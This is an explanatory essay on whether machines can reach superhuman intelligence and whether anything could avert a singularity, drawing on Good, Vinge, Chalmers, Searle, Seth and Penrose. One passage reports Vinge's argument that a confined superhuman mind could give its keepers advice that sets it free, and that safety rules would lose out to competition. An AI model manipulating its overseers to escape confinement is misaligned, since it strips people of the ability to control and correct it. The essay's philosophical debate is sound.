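# Whether machines can reach high intelligence, and whether economic, political or social forces could avert a singularity

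## What is the singularity, and how might it fail to happen?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human mind, and those minds begin to drive further progress. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge first wrote about it in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, explained that he chose the word by analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly, and physics, where it is a place beyond which prediction becomes much harder. In his usage, older ways of predicting the future fail once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress.

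Most writers think a singularity would come about through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. This process is also called recursive self-improvement. If it runs far enough, it ends in superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the ablest humans across nearly all intellectual work.

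### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

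Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop these words. Barrat also recounts that a colleague of Good's saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when the usual method of making brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

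Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks like a good guess today. He also thought someone would probably build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he reversed his view of the outcome, though apparently not of the mechanism. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

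Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, widened the argument beyond a single machine. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might themselves become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
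- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The computer, network and interface routes all depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extrapolated from that trend and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints comments from 2003 in which he stood by the range and added that the biological route also depends indirectly on hardware. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain.

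He argued by analogy with evolution that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. The analogy concerns the speed of the search and gives no reason to think that the problems stay equally hard as the search goes on. Much of the later debate depends on whether they do.

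### Vinge on whether it can be avoided

Vinge began his discussion of whether the Singularity can be avoided by considering that it might never come, and asked what people would see in that case. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that no computer can reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle, who argues that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Vinge called their arguments widely respected and did not try to answer them.

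Vinge turned instead to a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, that is, in physical materials such as silicon rather than neurons. This agreement is weak evidence because, as Vinge admitted, a workshop with that title was unlikely to attract doubters.

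The participants disagreed about hardware. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubled every two years, a thousandfold gap would close in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. A large gap would therefore only delay the Singularity, unless hardware stopped improving before the gap closed.

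Vinge described a scenario in which hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work that further improvement required. The world would have very powerful machines and superb signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

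Vinge remarked that this picture was very like the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). According to the Kirkus review, Stent tied the Western belief in progress to the work ethic and to satisfaction in conquering a hostile nature, and thought that the belief's accelerating success would soon destroy it. Stent's reasons were thus cultural, while Vinge's were technical. But Stent had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to make his forecast fail, so Vinge could treat Stent's future and the singularity as alternatives.

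By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might build computers with enough raw power but never learn to create the software that would organise the parts into a superhuman mind. He half-seriously proposed a counterpoint to Moore's Law, the exponential improvement of computer hardware, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in ability.

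Vinge's best-known claim is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He wrote that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. His only example of a ban was the fictional prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

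Vinge was equally doubtful that superhuman machines could be confined. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with advice for them that incidentally set it free. Designers could build rules into the machine, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, which competition would then favour. His argument against prohibition also relies on competition.

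### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007) explored in more detail how the Singularity might fail to happen in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and offered the alternatives as a planning exercise.

In Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, programmers never learn to exploit the hardware they have. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Attempts at total automation end in disasters, such as a bug in an air-traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Because nobody can use more advanced chips, demand for them falls and manufacturers slow down, even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. Research in materials science then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Simple, regular components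 such as data storage keep improving the longest. The Singularity has still not arrived in 2040, and elderly enthusiasts are asking where it is.

Vinge sketched three long-run scenarios. In "A Return to MADness", nations under environmental stress return to the Cold War's nuclear stand-off of mutually assured destruction, and one "bad afternoon" brings civilisation down. "The Golden Age" resembles Stent's future: population declines peacefully to around three billion, and living standards become high everywhere. In "The Wheel of Time", catastrophes and recoveries alternate for thousands of years. Vinge considered this the most probable of the three.

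### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Good and Vinge wrote quickly and left many steps implicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the case so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

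1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

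Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation that behaved like a human would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Observers exist only where that luck held, so human existence is poor evidence of the odds. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this objection and a related worry about complexity.

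The argument for the second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but brain emulation probably is not, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He thinks the premise holds either way, because emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method.

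The third premise is Good's argument, which Chalmers says rests on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so can each successor. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The thesis does not determine how long a generation lasts, and on that question Chalmers appeals to the faster hardware on which such systems would run.

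### Where the argument can break

Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three classes. Structural obstacles prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles keep growth in one capacity from producing growth in the capacities people care about. Manifestation obstacles, his term for the defeaters, stop systems from using capacities they have. Together with Vinge's scenarios, these give four ways a singularity could fail to happen.

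**Machines might never be intelligent enough.** Assessing this possibility depends largely on separating intelligence, meaning what a system can do, such as prove theorems, design chips or plan a campaign, from consciousness, meaning whether it experiences anything while doing so. Searle accepts that a machine might behave just as a person does, but denies that this alone would make it understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Vinge blurs the distinction when he describes computers as "awake", but his argument requires only that they be intelligent.

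Penrose's objection is harder to set aside because he denies that computers can have the capacity for human-level intelligence. Chalmers answers that AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if the brain uses some noncomputational physical process, engineers might build devices that use it too. Human intelligence might also be near the upper limit of what is possible, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit.

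Even if machines fall short, Vinge's other routes to a singularity remain. He thought "intelligence amplification", or enhancing people through networks and interfaces, was a much easier road than pure AI, because in humans nature has already solved the hardest problems. His examples were teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments and, further off, direct links to the brain. An enhanced human brain keeps whatever Penrose or Searle believe a computer lacks, so Vinge conceded more than he needed to when he wrote that the world might never see a Singularity if either critic was right. A general halt in hardware progress would be a bigger obstacle, because all four of his routes depend to some degree on better hardware. Chalmers also expects enhancement to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue limits the speed of thought and the brain's architecture may limit its scope.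 A singularity without intelligent machines would probably be slower and smaller.

**Improvement might not compound.** Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Suppose one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, and each later one by half as much as the one before. Improvement would never stop, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. An explosion therefore depends on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers has only suggestive support. He points out that Turing's design ability was only modestly greater than an average person's, yet this was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

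A teacher at one of his talks illustrated the weakness with a parody: a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing AI is different.

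Correlation obstacles could also prevent a singularity. A system's programming ability might grow explosively while its skill at science or diplomacy hardly improved. Chalmers leaves open how closely such abilities are correlated, though he suspects the correlation would be strong enough to matter.

**Resources might run out, or a disaster might intervene.** Chalmers calls these situational defeaters. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of energy or something similar, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+ and thinks much the same of money. Vinge's scenario of collapsing demand for chips is an economic version of this failure. Chalmers lists war as a possible cause of the singularity failing to happen, while in Vinge's 2007 talk war follows that failure.

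**People might prevent it.** Chalmers uses the term "motivational defeaters" for obstacles such as disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they saw no advantage in being replaced. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Vinge's position is much stronger, since it requires every attempt at prevention to fail. A ban that held for fifty years would refute his forecast of a Singularity by 2030, but Chalmers's conclusion could still come true after the ban collapsed, because it allows for centuries.

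## Does intelligence depend on what it is made of?

Every undisputed mind belongs to a living animal. That might be because living tissue can do something silicon cannot, or only because evolution had no other material available. A singularity through AI requires machines that can do the intellectual work of the most capable people. Many arguments about what minds are made of are instead about consciousness, or about understanding, in the sense of whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine itself. Such an argument could be sound without contradicting Vinge's forecast.

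### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Functionalism holds that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that causes distress and attempts to get away. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the view in the 1960s. A rival view, the identity theory, held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam objected that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is laid out very differently from a human's, so pain cannot be one particular state of the human brain.

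In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that functional organisation covers both a system's outward behaviour and its internal causal structure, including how its mental states affect one another. Computational functionalism adds that the organisation that matters is computational, so any device that runs the right program would have a mind. Seth doubts this and points out that multiple realisability does not establish it, because some materials may be unsuitable. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisation is as common as Putnam's followers suppose. They count only cases in which two systems perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways.

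These disputes matter less for intelligence than for pain. If a machine proves a theorem, the proof is valid whether or not the machine went through the same states as a mathematician.

A well-known thought experiment supports functionalism about consciousness. Surgeons replace all of a person's brain cells, one at a time, with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the original cells did. The brain's functional organisation stays the same, and the person behaves just as before. Replacing one cell presumably makes no difference to what the person feels. If replacing all of them does, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually while the person goes on describing it as vividly as ever.

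In a second version of Chalmers's thought experiment, a switch passes control of the body back and forth between the brain and a silicon duplicate. If the material mattered to experience, the person's experience would change each time the switch was flipped, with no effect on behaviour. Chalmers finds such results so implausible that he concludes experience depends wholly on functional organisation.

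According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block replies that the replacement story assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on the material, the surgery would affect it, and the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes about animal minds, denies that the devices could do what the story requires. He argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that as silicon replaces living cells, both how the brain works and how the person behaves must change more and more.

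Seth gives examples of what the devices would have to reproduce. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that silicon substitutes would therefore have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signalling to their metabolism.

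These objections seriously weaken the argument about consciousness, which requires an exact duplicate. They are much weaker evidence that silicon could not be as capable as a brain. A person whose reactions differed slightly in timing would behave differently but not necessarily worse, and silicon doesn't need protection from the by-products of metabolism. But the thought experiment is no evidence that silicon can match a brain's abilities, because it assumes a device can do everything a neuron does.

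### Chalmers's argument from brain emulation

For evidence about ability, the emulation argument is more useful. Chalmers states it in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Every other organ in the body appears to be a machine in Chalmers's sense, a system of parts that follow laws. Someone might hold that the brain is an exception because a nonphysical mind steers it in ways that no device could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. He also discusses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Dreyfus's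 view still allows for machines that work differently, such as artificial neural networks, which have since become the main method of AI.

The premise about emulation assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. Seth cautions that digital computers can only approximate continuous processes and cannot exactly reproduce chaotic ones, in which tiny differences grow without limit. But Chalmers requires only that the simulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation could be just as intelligent as a particular person without predicting exactly what that person will say next Tuesday.

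The words "before long" are harder to defend. We can know that a close enough simulation is possible in principle without knowing how much detail it would need or what it would cost. A simulation that had to follow every molecule might remain out of reach for a very long time. The last premise is true almost by definition if intelligence is measured by behaviour. The argument therefore makes a strong case that machines can be intelligent, but a much weaker one that emulation will make them so within any particular period. Engineers may build intelligent machines by some other method first.

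### Searle's Chinese Room

The most famous argument on the other side is the Chinese Room. Searle (1980) presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give similar answers, and supporters of strong AI took this to mean that it understood the story. Searle tested the idea by imagining himself in the computer's place:

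1. He sits locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes.
2. People outside give him a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for matching it to the first.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that specify which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the English rules the program.
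5. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

Searle still does not understand a word of Chinese. He has everything a program could give a computer, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. But when he answers questions about English stories, he knows what the words mean. In his terms, a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, or meaning. He repeated the argument in *Scientific American* (1990) and applied it to perception and thinking as well as language.

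Searle had tried the example on people working in AI, and he answered the replies he heard most often. The systems reply, which he associated with Berkeley, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

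Some defenders respond that the man would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accused his opponents of insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese. But he has not proved that it doesn't, since his claim about what the Chinese system knows is the point in dispute. Nor does the man's own ignorance of Chinese settle the question, because a person can contain a process without having access to what it does, as everyone does with their own visual processing.

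In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer is put inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle observed that proposing this concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the program might simulate each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could reproduce the firings by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, he argued, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

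Searle believed that things other than brains could think. When asked whether a machine could think, he replied that people are such machines. He said that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one could think, and that something with quite different chemistry might too. Martians, for example, might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He thought experiment would have to settle the question, just as it would have to settle whether photosynthesis can occur without chlorophyll. But he insisted that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's and could not get them simply by running a program.

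If the argument is sound, running a program is not enough to produce understanding. This does not rule out capable behaviour, because step 5 assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about chip design instead of hamburgers, and the rules were as good, engineers could build the chips that the room described. A series of such rooms, each producing the rules for a better one, would be an intelligence explosion, even though none of the rooms understood anything.

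It is hard to use Searle's Chinese Room to argue that machines will stop improving because they lack understanding. That argument works only if the lack of understanding makes their answers worse, but the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as those of someone who understands Chinese.

### Metabolism and biological naturalism

Biological naturalism, Searle's name for his own view, now covers a family of theories on which consciousness depends on features of living things that ordinary computers lack. Godfrey-Smith emphasises metabolism, the chemical activity by which cells maintain themselves. It happens in water at the scale of nanometres, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. In this "molecular storm", the parts of a cell work by biasing random movements so that something useful happens on average, rather than by pushing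 one another about like gears.

A computer may share some broad functions with a brain, such as learning and perception, but it shares few of the finer ones. Cells maintain themselves, control their boundaries and exchange many kinds of signals. Living systems also change a little every time they act, whereas engineers build computers to change only when a program requires it. Godfrey-Smith presents this as a kind of functionalism, since what counts is still what a system does, but he thinks much finer details count than most functionalists suppose.

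He sees no reason to think that the usual sort of AI system could have experience like a human's, but he rejects Searle's view that its thinking would be fake. In his view, a system without a metabolism can really remember and infer, though it does so differently from a human.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, adds a more specific candidate for what computers lack. Besides the signals that pass from neuron to neuron, brains have slower electrical rhythms that extend over large regions. A computer can calculate such rhythms, but they do not occur in its hardware. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues found that they could tell which object a fly was attending to from its "beta" rhythms. When they used a reward circuit to turn the fly's attention to a normally less interesting object, the beta rhythms changed too. In people, researchers improved performance on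 memory tasks by using a device on the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronized.

If rhythms help memory by getting distant neurons to fire together, a program can coordinate its parts in some other way, so the memory result may not limit what machines can do. Godfrey-Smith himself suspects that having a nervous system makes a large difference to felt experience but affects only the fine details of cognition.

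The negative part of Seth's argument is that simulating something does not usually produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates rain. A simulated brain would be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, and Seth thinks people have assumed this without good reason.

The positive part of Seth's argument begins with the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its errors. He thinks this prediction evolved mainly to regulate the body and keep it alive. Even single cells maintain themselves by continually rebuilding their own material. Computers don't do this. He concludes that a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based. He adds that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

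Several commentaries on Seth's article dispute his view of which systems can be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case machines might have them too. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can convincingly limit which materials can support consciousness. *Steam-engine naturalism* criticises the perspective that Seth builds on predictive processing and related theories. These objections concern consciousness, and machines could be highly capable whichever side is right.

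Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of most kinds of intelligence may count as the real thing. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no rain, a simulated calculation gives a usable answer.

He does raise the possibility that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological organisation that no computer could simulate well enough, which would limit what machines can do. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living material gives access to distinctive kinds of competence. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) distinguishes the version of biological naturalism according to which familiar kinds of computer cannot achieve some crucial function or behaviour, and does not find it entirely compelling.

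A theory of this kind would predict a ceiling on machine intelligence only if it identified a task that computers cannot do. Seth comes closest when he lists abilities linked to consciousness in which the AI of his day was weak, such as learning from little data, generalising quickly to new situations and judging its own reliability. But he thinks engineers can probably provide these abilities by methods unlike the brain's, and he recommends such methods to reduce the risk of making something conscious by accident.

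### Energy and speed

Arguments from energy bear more directly on what machines can do. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), Paul Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, argues that all real information processing depends on energy, and that energy use depends on the material. He concludes that information processing also depends on the material, so thinking cannot run on just anything. He admits that this is not a strict deduction and claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

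He mainly criticizes the habit of reasoning about minds as if they were Turing machines, the abstract devices with which Alan Turing defined computation. A Turing machine has an endless tape and needs no power. Two devices can be equivalent in that theory even if one needs far more time and electricity than the other.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on 2020 computers. That is as much as a nuclear power plant produces, and 25 million times what the brain uses.

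Much of the gap seems to come from how engineers arrange the silicon, rather than from silicon itself. IBM's TrueNorth, a "neuromorphic" chip with a design modelled on the brain, runs a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 6 kilowatts, although TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones and this estimate leaves out communication between chips. The half-gigawatt figure is also the power needed to imitate a brain neuron by neuron, and a machine might do the same intellectual work without that.

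Thagard's argument is a weak refutation of functionalism. He uses "depends on" to mean that changing the material causes important changes in the processing. A functionalist can agree that a computation requires more resources on one material than on another and still maintain that it is the same computation. Thagard also says that AI is not impossible, and that engineers might achieve it by methods that ignore how human minds work.

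His argument is much stronger as a claim about practical ability. An animal that recognises a predator too slowly gets eaten, however accurate its brain is. Thagard remarks that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and power-hungry to be useful, and the same is surely true of Searle's water pipes. An intelligence explosion requires a great deal of fast thinking, so the energy used for each piece of work limits how many systems can run and how quickly they improve. High energy requirements could slow an explosion or stop it early, even if silicon can support every kind of intelligence.

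Silicon has a speed advantage over neurons. Neurons typically fire around a hundred times a second, while ordinary chips perform trillions of operations in that time. The brain makes up for this by running its billions of neurons in parallel, but a machine can also work in parallel, and it can be larger than a brain.

Digital computers use some of their energy to constantly correct errors, so that software gives the same result on any suitable machine. Such software can outlast each machine it runs on. Seth discusses the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 distinction between this "immortal" computation and "mortal" computation. He infers that brains, being so efficient, probably perform mortal computations if they compute at all, and that these are inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. He uses this to cast doubt on conscious AI.

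The immortality of AI systems would help an intelligence explosion. What a brain has learned dies with it, and each new human expert has to study the subject from the beginning. Once a company has trained one capable AI system, it can run as many identical copies as its chips and electricity allow.

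## Do mathematics or biology limit what a computer can think?

Searle's Chinese Room argument, even if sound, does not rule out a machine that behaves as capably as any person. Other critics of AI argue that people can do things no computer ever will. If they are right, and those things matter for science and engineering, an intelligence explosion might never start. Their arguments also imply that machines will fail at certain tasks, and people can now test some of these predictions.

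### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas-Penrose argument

The best-known argument of this sort rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In its modern form, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement the system can neither prove nor refute.

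Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F), and since that is what G(F) states, G(F) is true. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

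In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman (1995) points out that basic arithmetic is enough to prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". F can therefore prove this conditional as well as a person can. It lacks only a proof of its own consistency.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

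1. Suppose that some formal system F, or equivalently some computer program, captures all the mathematical reasoning a person is capable of.
2. The person knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion, and so knows that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so the person can conclude from Gödel's theorem that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. No formal system captures human mathematical reasoning.

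Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence, a sentence the machine cannot prove. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences indefinitely has one of its own.

Turing had already objected that each such victory is over only one machine, and that people give wrong answers too. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question that defeats it "niggling, even trivial". This concession makes the argument much less important for a singularity, because a program that designed chips better than any engineer could still start an intelligence explosion even if it could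 not assert one peculiar sentence about itself.

Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act", but Vinge's forecast does not depend on whether it is called a machine.

### Can people know that their own reasoning is sound?

Most of the dispute is about step 2. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) grants for the sake of argument that human reasoning is sound, but asks how anyone could know that a particular F is sound. A person shown an F as complex as a brain might have no idea whether it is consistent.

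Penrose answered that people could inspect F's axioms and rules one by one and see that each is acceptable. Chalmers objects that a program simulating a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent axiom system, but the resulting rules might be as hard to understand as the brain. Learning from brain scans that human reasoning is F would not help either, because the scans are information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent F from learning about its own consistency with outside help.

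*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler version of the argument that most commentators missed. Suppose I know that I am F. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". I can therefore see that G(F′) is true. But knowing that I am F makes me equivalent to F′, which cannot prove G(F′). If the argument works, people could never discover which program they are. Chalmers thinks this version avoids the obvious flaws of earlier ones.

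Chalmers nevertheless thinks Penrose blames the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, he considers any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic, knows what it believes and knows that it draws simple logical consequences. He then adds the assumption that this reasoner is certain it never believes a contradiction.

1. Gödel's method yields a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S".
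2. The reasoner sees that if it believed S, it would believe that it believed S. It would also believe that it did not, because that is what S states. It would then believe a contradiction.
3. Since it is certain that it never does so, it concludes that it does not believe S.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to S. The reasoner now believes S, and so it believes a contradiction after all.

This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so a mind that worked by some noncomputable process would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. Chalmers therefore rejects the assumption that people know unassailably that they are sound, and doing so leaves open whether they are computers.

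Lucas argued that humans are consistent because, although they contradict themselves, they treat contradictions as mistakes and remove them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. He added that we must assume we are consistent if thought is to be possible. These are decent reasons for confidence, but they fall short of the certainty that step 2 needs, and a computer with a good record of finding and correcting its errors could have the same reasons to think itself consistent.

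Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he finds no support for that view in Penrose's argument. He lists many technical slips, such as blurring the distinction between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. Feferman thinks that Penrose's case would survive if these were corrected, but that it proves less than Penrose wants. It shows that if mathematicians can come to know that F is sound, they can establish something that F cannot. They might still be using a sound procedure whose soundness they cannot know.

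Penrose ties knowledge of soundness to Platonism, the view that mathematicians grasp independently existing objects such as infinite sets. Feferman replies that few philosophers of mathematics hold this view. Gödel held it but drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose, arguing in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The second possibility is compatible with people being machines.

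The strict prediction of the Lucas-Penrose argument is almost impossible to test, because the Gödel sentence of a program as complicated as a brain would be far too long for anyone to read, and nobody could tell whether the program was consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* mentions a family of objections to such idealisations.

A looser prediction is that computers will lack the understanding that mathematical discovery requires. Feferman agreed with Penrose about this, and contrasted the insight and inspiration of working mathematicians with a machine that searches through every possible proof. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had long failed to find, which counts heavily against this prediction.

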